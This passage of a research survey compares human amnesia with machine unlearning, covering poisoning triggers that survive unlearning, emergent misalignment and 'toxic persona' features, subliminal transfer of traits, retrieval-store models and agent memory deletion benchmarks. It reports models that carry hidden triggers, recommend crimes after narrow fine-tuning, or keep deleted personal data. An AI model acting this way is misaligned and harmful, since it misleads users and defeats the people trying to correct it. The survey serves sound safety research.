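A better experiment would use a preference that depends on the facts, as in the study where Korsakoff patients preferred the man with the good biography. Researchers could fine-tune a model on invented biographies, confirm that it favors the good man, and then unlearn the biographies. Newly taught facts suit this experiment because they seem to be the easiest to remove. The researchers would need to run the relearning test on a separate copy so that retraining did not affect the preference. If the biographies stayed lost in that test and the original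 copy still favored the good man, that would be reasonable evidence of a disposition that no longer depends on the facts.

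## Whether dispositions outlast the data that produced them

The most direct test of the amnesia analogy would be to remove the data that gave a model some disposition and check whether the disposition remained. Few researchers have set out to run this test, but several have run similar experiments, mostly while studying how to repair a model that learned something harmful.

### The retraining standard

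To tell whether a disposition has outlasted its data, a researcher has to know how the model would have behaved without the data. The best guide is a second model, trained from scratch in the same way on everything else. The original definition of machine unlearning uses this comparison. If D is the full training set and F is the part to remove, called the forget set, then

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

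Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the definition compares probabilities. In a common version, for any set of outcomes S,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and half of all retrained models would refuse a certain request. Then between about 44% and 56% of unlearned models may refuse it.

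Deeb and Roger required an unlearned model to keep no information about a fact. The retraining standard is more lenient, because the model may keep whatever the remaining data would have taught it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognize circles and stars. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still recognizes the circles, because it has seen many others, but gets the star wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues call this removal of particular examples "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior, so that the model matches one that never saw any example of it.

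A disposition may therefore survive unlearning because the removed data had a lasting effect, as the pin did on Claparède's patient, or because other data taught the same thing. A chatbot that stays polite after a developer removes a thousand polite conversations probably learned politeness from the rest. To separate the two explanations, Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure called cross-influence, the difference that training on one example makes to the model's response to another. If a model refuses a new dangerous request 90% of the time when trained with a certain example and 60% of the time when trained without it, the cross-influence is 30 percentage points. Claparède could compare his patient's behavior before and after the pinprick, since she had let him shake her hand on the day he pricked her.

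*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that training can leave "derived capabilities", general behavior that persists when the model no longer reproduces the examples behind it. Suppose a company takes worked math solutions from another company's model without permission and trains its own model on them. After unlearning, its model might refuse to repeat the solutions but still solve new problems better because it trained on them. Under the retraining standard, that improvement should disappear too.

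Yoon and colleagues' examples include improved math, which is a skill, but also habits of style and hidden reactions to a trigger, which are closer to dispositions. They point out that common tests would miss all of these. Many benchmarks measure how much a model's answers overlap with the forgotten ones and count zero overlap as success, although a retrained model would often get an answer partly right. Their paper presents an argument and no new experiments, and its main evidence about unwanted behavior comes from research on data poisoning.

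### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change its behavior. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) typically poisoned 1.5% of a training set and then tried to undo the effect with eight unlearning methods. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

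In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They corrupted the answers for the 355 of 25,000 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". The model learned to give the wrong answer when a review mentioned Disney, and none of the six methods they tried on this model removed that learned reaction to the cue.

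The researchers suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not affect, though they checked this only in simple linear models. To see why this would matter, suppose one weight has an effect only when the word "Disney" appears, and the poison has moved it from 0 to 1. Once the 355 reviews are removed, no remaining review contains the word, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero. Further training therefore leaves the weight at 1, whereas retraining from scratch without those reviews would have left it at 0.

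Another kind of poison, which lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy, was easier to undo. The table gives the percentage of test pictures the classifier labeled correctly.

| Model | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| After further training on clean pictures | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| After retraining only the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
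| After gradient ascent on the poisoned pictures | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained from scratch without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean pictures repaired 80% of the damage in the first case and 87% in the second. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing among ten labels. But labeling pictures accurately is a skill, and its recovery does not suggest that a specific reaction would be equally easy to correct.

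The researchers also added faint random noise to some pictures. The noise hardly affected the classifier's answers but left a trace in its weights. They could detect this trace by comparing the noise with the model's sensitivity to small changes in each picture. The comparison gave a score that would average about 0 if there were no trace. In one classifier, the average was 0.35 away from 0 before unlearning and 0.23 away afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace remained.

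These were small models, and other researchers have reported that one of the eight methods does remove simpler kinds of poison. A bigger problem for the amnesia analogy is that nobody established that GPT-2 had lost the poisoned reviews. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a standard test of whether a model has seen particular examples, and it found little sign of the poisoned ones after unlearning. But in the image classifier, it had found little sign of them before unlearning either. The Disney reaction therefore survived an attempt to remove the reviews, but we don't know whether it would survive their actual loss.

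### The order of training

The result of unlearning also depends on when a model learned the material. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several language models on the same four datasets, which taught instruction following, facts about invented authors, math and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other datasets stayed in the same order. The researchers then used the same methods to unlearn the refusals from every copy.

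The table shows what gradient ascent did to Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are average log-probabilities, so a larger number means a larger change.

| When the model learned refusals | Fall in the probability of refusing (log scale) | Change in the probability of correct facts about the authors (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.5 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 |

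Yu and colleagues found that refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had only just learned them, for nearly every model and method. Deeb and Roger, however, suspected that what a model learns late is superficial and easy to remove. The two results are hard to compare, because Deeb and Roger also trained the model to keep other material, while Yu and colleagues used only the refusals.

The last column is relevant to the analogy because this experiment removed a disposition and measured the effect on facts. Unlearning the refusals always disturbed the facts, but by very different amounts. In this model, how separate the refusals and facts appeared depended partly on the order in which the model learned them.

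A simplified case suggests why. Gradient ascent on a squared error magnifies any difference between two models. If one weight differs by 0.01 between them and each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, it reaches 0.38 after 20 steps. There is only one retrained model, so two models that are moving apart can't both match it. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear models under gradient ascent, and their language models diverged within a few steps. The proof does not cover methods that also train on data the model should keep. The retraining standard still has meaning, because a developer who knows the original training order can repeat it without the forget set.

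In a smaller experiment, the researchers came close to testing whether a tendency can outlast particular examples. They taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded harmful replies, and a refusal, to each of 40 unsafe requests. They then made the model unlearn one of the harmful replies. In four of the six training orders, the other harmful reply stayed about as likely as before. In the other two, both harmful replies became less likely than the refusal. The tendency to comply outlasted one set of examples in most cases, but the model had also been trained on the surviving replies, so it may have just remembered them.

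*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that making a model unlearn its disposition to refuse requests on one narrow subject can also make it misbehave on others. The effect tended to be larger for subjects that the model represented similarly to the first. Training on examples from the affected subjects during the unlearning largely prevented it.

### Emergent misalignment

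In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

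The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Slightly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so the loss of learned refusals can't fully explain it.

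In emergent misalignment, as in the pin case, a narrow experience produces a tendency that goes far beyond it. Unlike the habits of Bayley's amnesic patients, this tendency also carries over to situations very different from the training.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks the model's internal activity into features, 2.1 million in this case, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked out the thousand features whose activity had risen most after the harmful training, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the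 misaligned models behave better.

One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Imitating a villain makes bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the villain character, which would then affect the model's replies on every subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar persona features in four models with public weights. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

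Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They report that a model misbehaves more on questions that it represents as similar to its training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and misbehavior averaged −0.73. They found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. This looks more like theories of memory in which people judge a new item by its similarity to stored examples. If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, the tendency to misbehave is less like a character trait, and how far it spreads depends on the examples that produced it.

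### How quickly good conduct returns

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by further training the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time on good examples. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after the same amount of correct health advice.

It seems unlikely that a hundred or so answers about health could teach a model from scratch not to recommend bank robbery, so the harmful training had probably hidden the good disposition without erasing it. But as with the ten examples that restored refusals in Llama 2 7B, there is no comparison with a model that never had the disposition.

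On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The narrow habit of writing insecure code was therefore harder to undo than the broad misconduct, at least with examples from another field.

Rao, Gong and colleagues doubt that recovery is as quick as it looks (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model and did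 not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so the earlier result may still hold, though it would be more convincing if repeated with answers of similar length.

### Whether factual knowledge changed too

Emergent misalignment looks like a good candidate for one half of a double dissociation between dispositions and facts, because the models' behavior changes a great deal while they stay fluent. But the main experiments by Wang and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o could still recall the facts it knew before the harmful training.

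Strengthening the toxic persona feature led models to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. This suggests that different features control different kinds of misconduct. The error rate can't show what a model has forgotten, however, because a model that has learned to mislead people may give a wrong answer while the right one is still in its weights.

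A fair test would have to separate knowing a fact from being willing to state it. Researchers could ask the model the same factual questions before the harmful training, after it, and again after brief training on good examples from an unrelated subject. If the model lost correct answers after the harmful training but gave them again at the last stage, it would have retained those facts throughout.

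*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers the most detailed evidence about where such a disposition comes from, though it is one author's study of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The author gave the model identical answers, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences for medicine, finance, sports and code had a good deal in common. They defined a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", in the model before it had any harmful training.

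*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* then describes what happened when the author removed these directions from the model's activity.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

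Removing the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. So the directions were needed for the disposition to form, but most of it could be expressed without them afterwards. Facts might work similarly, so a disposition could depend on a fact when it forms but not later.

The experiment did not cleanly separate conduct from other learning. The model that avoided broad misalignment also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was trained on. It scored 0 for following that advice, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary misaligned model. The experiment measured both outcomes on the same scale of good and bad conduct, so a general improvement in conduct would lower both scores. The tests covered conduct and fluency but not factual recall.

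One of the failed attempts described earlier to edit the disposition out of the weights included a check much like a relearning test. The check artificially strengthened the persona directions in the edited model, and misbehavior returned as strongly as in an unedited model. About 97% of the persona activity was back in the directions the edit had cleared, so the edit had at most hidden the disposition.

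### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a disposition from training data that, unlike the data in the cases above, has no visible connection with it. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and have it write lists of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on these lists and becomes more inclined to favor owls, although the lists contain no words.

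The student probably picks up the preference because the change that makes the teacher favor owls also slightly alters which numbers it writes. When the student learns to produce the same numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did. More harmful traits can pass between models too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment reached a student even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored each word. The transfer was stronger than when the student trained on text from the teacher.

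The student has a preference but never had a relevant fact to forget, whereas Claparède's patient felt the pin and Boswell met the people he came to like. Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that a disposition can form without any statement of a reason for it, but it does not test whether a disposition survives the loss of facts. The student had also learned what owls are in its earlier training, and it might not be able to prefer them without that knowledge.

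Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, examined what happens to such a preference once the numbers are gone. The optimizer that Xu used keeps a running average m of the recent slopes of the loss, and each new slope g changes it a little:

new m = β × m + (1 − β) × g

If β is 0.9, a typical value, a slope still has 43% of its initial influence on the average after eight updates. Xu copied only this average from a student trained on the owl teacher's numbers into one trained on ordinary numbers. At first, the second student's weights and answers stayed the same. As it continued training on data unrelated to owls, its weights began to change in ways that came from the owl teacher. Reproducing the full effect required copying the weights as well.

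The trace's effect also depended on later training. Xu trained students with the same trace on three specially designed continuations, each only a few updates long, and compared them with students that had no trace. The score was the log-probability of the owl answer minus that of an alternative. The trace lowered this score by 0.66 in one continuation, barely changed it in another and raised it by 0.66 in the third. Across 42 ordinary continuations, the trace strengthened the owl preference in 29 and weakened it in 13.

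This complicates the question of whether a disposition is hidden or erased, because a trace of past training can survive in the weights and push behavior in the opposite direction from that training. The experiments used small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and measured small differences in probability, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the character of a large chatbot. The running average matters only during training, because a model needs only its weights to answer questions.

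### Dispositions that depend on stated facts

There is also evidence that some dispositions depend on what a model has learned about the world. In the best-known example, from the original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same flawed code, but the requests now said it was for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A statement of fact about why someone wanted the code had changed which disposition the model acquired.

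The result may not hold for smaller models. In the persona-subspace study's repeat of the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained with the explanation. The expected difference appeared only in a finer measurement of how the first training step would change the probability of bad answers.

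Training on documents can also change a model's behavior. Vetter and colleagues cite studies that improved it by filtering the pretraining documents or by adding carefully chosen ones later. Their own experiment suggests that subject matter alone is often not enough to change behavior. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must matter.

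Stories about villains, however, are a poor test of whether beliefs affect conduct, because they don't give a model a reason to treat anyone differently. A document stating that a certain charity steals its donations would give it one. A model that believed the document might stop recommending the charity, and if it stopped because of that belief, correcting the belief should lead it to recommend the charity again. A general dislike of the charity, by contrast, might persist after the model had forgotten the accusation.

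A preference can outlast most of the facts that produced it and still depend partly on remembering them. The Korsakoff patients still preferred the man with the good biography after forgetting most of the facts behind that preference. But their preference was weaker than that of people who remembered more, so part of it may still have depended on those facts.

No published study appears to have given a language model a set of facts and an attitude based on them, removed the facts, and then measured the attitude.

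The experiment with invented biographies described earlier would do this, but it would also need the comparison that the retraining standard requires. A model might favor one of the two men because of his name, so the researchers would have to train another copy the same way but without the biographies. If that copy chose the good man half the time and the unlearned model chose him 80% of the time, only the 30-point difference could be a lasting effect of the biographies.

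## Language models with a separate store for facts

An experimenter has to change a standard model's weights to remove invented biographies from it, and can't be sure that the change affects nothing else. Removal would be simpler in limited-memory language models, which learn to look facts up in a separate database instead of memorizing them. The premise that facts and dispositions share one set of weights is therefore much less true of these models.

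*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design. Its example is a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica, to Letizia Bonaparte. The weights should learn the general part, that people have mothers and are born somewhere at some time, while the date and the names go into the database. The model had to write out each query in words. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) described a version that searches with the model's hidden state instead.

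### How Co-LMLM keeps facts out of its weights

The first step is to mark the facts in the training text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 60,000 documents and, for each fact, wrote a question that it answers. The researchers used these examples to train two smaller models, one that finds facts and one that writes questions, then ran both over the whole training set.

Co-LMLM then learns to predict the next piece of text, as usual, but the loss skips everything inside a marked fact:

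L = −Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | earlier text), for positions t outside marked facts

Suppose the model gives Napoleon's date of birth a probability of 0.001. In ordinary training this would add about 6.9 to the loss, and the optimizer would change the weights to make the date more likely. Here the date adds nothing to the loss, but the model still learns to produce a marker where a fact should begin and to continue the sentence after the fact.

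A second loss teaches the model to search. Let f be its hidden state at a marker and q its hidden state after reading the matching question. Training increases

exp(f·q/τ) / Σ exp(f·q<sub>k</sub>/τ)

where f·q measures how similar the two are, the sum covers all the questions in the current batch, and τ is 0.07. If the right question has a similarity of 0.8 and a single wrong one has 0.6, the right one gets about 95% of the total.

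After training, the researchers run the finished model over the text once more. They save its hidden state at each marker as a key, paired with the wording of the fact. Wikipedia alone yields about 240 million entries. Later, whenever the model produces a marker, the software finds the closest key and inserts its wording, and the model continues from there. For example, when asked who wrote *Smoke*, the model retrieved "Lisa Unger" and repeated the name in its answer. If no key is similar enough, the model has to rely on its weights.

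### Recall with the store on and off

The table compares a Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters to an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Feldman and colleagues turned the store off by preventing the model from producing the marker.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM, store on | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
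| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FActScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Recall clearly depends on the store, but the scores in the last column are far from zero. Without the store, the model keeps three-fifths of its T-REx score and still writes more accurate biographies than the ordinary model. Some of this may be guesswork, since a model can often guess a plausible country or profession, but some must be knowledge left in the weights.

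The last column could also understate what the weights contain. Co-LMLM was trained to use a retrieved fact at certain points and was not trained to answer without one. A relearning test with the store off would give a better estimate.

Moving facts into a separate store did little harm to general ability. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 and the ordinary model 55.0; guessing would score 30.7. For versions trained only on Wikipedia, the averages were 40.6 and 41.8. But these are very small models, and the researchers report no such scores with the store turned off, so the experiment doesn't show directly that general ability survives when recall fails.

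Even with the store on, the model often fails to find a fact. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong entry in 32 of those cases, never searched for the answer in 12, and misused a correct entry in only one.

### Deleting entries

Hidden and erased facts are easier to tell apart in this design than in a standard model. Switching off retrieval hides every entry. Deleting an entry erases it from the store, though a copy may still exist elsewhere.

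Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They added the authors' biographies to the store, fine-tuned the model on the marked text, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the same authors and used negative preference optimization to unlearn the same 5% from its weights.

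TOFU applies the retraining standard by using a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never saw the deleted authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Co-LMLM passed without further training and without losing performance on other material. The ordinary model lost general performance and did much worse on the authors it was supposed to remember.

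This is a real advantage, though the comparison overstates it somewhat. Negative preference optimization is only one unlearning method, and newer ones do less damage. The ordinary model was also pretrained differently and for much longer. A p-value above 0.05 shows only that the test did not detect a difference.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) looked for surviving copies of deleted facts in the earlier model by Zhao and colleagues. They ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact and any entry that stated it under another name, then asked the model about it with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time.

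That figure probably makes the weights seem to hold fewer facts than they do. When retrieval was off, a lookup returned the word "unknown", and the model had learned to copy whatever a lookup returned. Feldman and colleagues blocked the lookup itself, so their model had to try to answer, and it got many more answers right. The two models differ, but the tests also measured different things.

With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time with the original database and 13.6% of the time with databases that Raeesi and Roed designed to be difficult. In one of these, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model retrieved the same fact from another entry, which listed the city as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States".

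### A lookup table inside the network

Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, puts the store inside the model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a large table whose rows the model selects by the last two or three tokens of the text. The phrase "Alexander the Great" always leads to the same rows. A gate α, between 0 and 1, then determines how much of the retrieved information v enters the model's hidden state h:

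new h = h + α × v

(The full version also smooths the result over neighboring tokens.) The gate depends on the context, so it can suppress a row that doesn't fit.

The main model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. It did better than a model of the same total size without a table, and the improvement was larger on a set of difficult reasoning problems (50.9 to 55.9) than on TriviaQA (48.8 to 50.7). Cheng and colleagues think the table replaces the processing that early layers would otherwise use to recognize familiar phrases. As evidence, they report that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without a table.

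They then switched the table off in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29–44% of its original score, and TriviaQA dropped the most. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81–93%.

This looks like amnesia with reading intact, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But their explanation of the improvement in reasoning suggests that the model may still hold some of the facts it seems to have lost. If the table helps the model recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, switching it off could leave the model unable to retrieve facts about her that are still in the MLP layers. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the model never trained without the table, which adds noise to the results. They concentrate on factual knowledge and reading because the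 contrast is clearest there.

A model given a separate store may not use it. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, describes a table of the same kind. During training the gates closed almost completely, averaging no more than 0.0141 at any point where the table fed into the network. Removing the table made almost no difference, and the released models don't have it. The report suggests that the early layers were already doing what the table was meant to do.

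### Agents that keep notes

Many AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, store notes on their conversations. The model's weights stay fixed, so deleting the notes should remove everything an agent learned from the user.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests this. It contains 50 long invented conversations in which users make 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or everything about their health. Each conversation has a twin in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the twin, so it can't score well by having a poor memory.

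The researchers tried six memory systems with up to three language models each. To pass, a system had to withhold the forgotten information even when asked trick questions, remember unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed on none. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails a request. But the systems also did poorly on direct questions alone, where their scores for forgetting ranged from 7% to 41%.

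Often a request to forget something removed nothing from the store. The simplest system saved the request as one more message and kept the information it was supposed to remove. Another wrote its notes once and never edited them. LangMem could delete information but sometimes deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget. When a user replaced an old fact with a new one, systems using the two stronger language models usually gave the new one, but trick questions led them to give the old one.

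Information also survives deletion because agents write new notes from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which 2,795 conversational turns produced 967 such notes. It also found that mem0, a widely used system, copies the text of a deleted note into its history. In an example from *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a user tells an agent a private code, and deleting the message does not remove the code from a summary the agent has already written. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that memory systems generally cannot trace and delete these copies.

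Even after every copy of a fact is deleted, the remaining notes may imply it. For example, someone may delete the message "I have diabetes" but leave others about insulin and test strips. *MemCut* (2026) measured how often facts could be recovered before and after deletion. The rate was 94–100% before and 85–99% after. It fell to 39–76% when a language model also selected related notes for deletion.

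*FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested three commercial products after all their memories had been deleted. In one condition, ChatGPT still revealed personal information in 26.7% of cases, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none.

Unlearning a fact in the weights doesn't remove it from an agent's prompt or database. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed secrets in an agent's weights, prompt or database. When the secret was in the prompt or database, tests such as TOFU, which examine only the weights, found no leak, yet the agent revealed it in 22–86% of queries.

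### How these stores compare with the hippocampus

| Memory | What it holds | How fast it takes in something new | Do its contents later reach the neocortex or the model's other weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | New events and facts | After one experience | Yes, gradually, on the standard account |
| Co-LMLM's store | Short pieces of text | After one pass over a document | No |
| Engram's table | Learned numbers for short phrases | Over many small training steps | No |
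| An agent's notes | Messages, extracted facts and summaries | During or soon after a conversation | Only if a developer trains the model on them |

An agent's notes and Co-LMLM's store resemble the hippocampus in that they can be updated quickly. But Engram's table changes gradually as the whole network trains, so in the theory of fast and slow learning systems it belongs with the neocortex.

None of the three stores passes its contents on to the rest of the model the way the hippocampus passes on memories, and Feldman and colleagues designed Co-LMLM's training to prevent such a transfer. Turning off Co-LMLM's store removes facts about ancient Rome as readily as facts about last year, whereas a patient with hippocampal damage would usually keep what they learned at school.

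The stores also differ in what they record. Episodic memory records particular events in one's own life, such as being pricked by a pin. An entry in Co-LMLM's store is closer to a line in an encyclopedia. It does identify its source document, whereas the patients who learned about Bob Hope's father couldn't say where they had learned about him. But the researchers created the entry after training, by running the finished model over the document, so it doesn't record the training step at which the model first processed that document.

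An agent's saved conversations are closer to episodic memory because they can record what a user said and when. But they work like a diary, and they contain nothing about the training that gave the model its character.

Deleting such a diary doesn't usually produce anything like the pin case. If the weights are fixed, any wariness an agent has picked up from a user is also in the notes, so deleting them removes it. The exception is when the deletion is incomplete. Suppose a user says that a certain supplier cheated her, and the agent stores her message along with a second note that says only "avoid this supplier". If she deletes her message and the second note survives, the agent will go on avoiding the supplier with no record of why. This would look very much like the woman who refused to shake hands, even though both notes could be in the same database.

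### What remains in the weights

Taking facts out of the weights doesn't separate the different things that remain there. In a check, the program that finds facts for Co-LMLM missed 19 of 723, and the model trains on missed facts as it does on any other text. Some of the automatically written questions also contain facts, which can then enter the weights. General knowledge, such as that people have mothers, stays in the weights by design.

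Skills and dispositions remain mixed with these leftovers. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, set out a known result that shows why. After ordinary training, the weights W of a linear layer, the basic component of attention and MLP layers, equal their starting values plus one term for each training example:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + Σ v<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

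Here x<sub>t</sub> is the layer's input for example t, and v<sub>t</sub> is the correction that example produced. Examples that teach grammar, teach courtesy or contain a fact the model missed all add to the same sum, and the model keeps only the total. Masking a fact removes its direct contribution, but the other contributions stay mixed together.

The store and the weights are not fully independent. Co-LMLM uses its own hidden states as keys, so fine-tuning that changes those states may make old entries harder to find. Feldman and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Training meant to change only the model's manner could therefore impair its recall, even with every entry still in the database.

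Neither Feldman and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report testing a model's values or character with the store turned off. Co-LMLM would currently be a poor subject for such a test because it has not been trained as a chatbot and has few settled dispositions to measure.

A later version, Co-LMLM, could be an unusually good subject because it reads each marked fact as context during training, and the loss includes the text that follows. Researchers could adapt the experiment with invented biographies proposed earlier by marking the facts in each biography and adding an unmarked remark about whether to trust the man. The facts would go mainly into the store and the attitude into the weights, so researchers could delete the entries instead of using unlearning. They would still need to check that the weights had not picked up the facts. They would also need to train a comparison model on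 the remarks alone, since the remarks might be enough to produce the preference.
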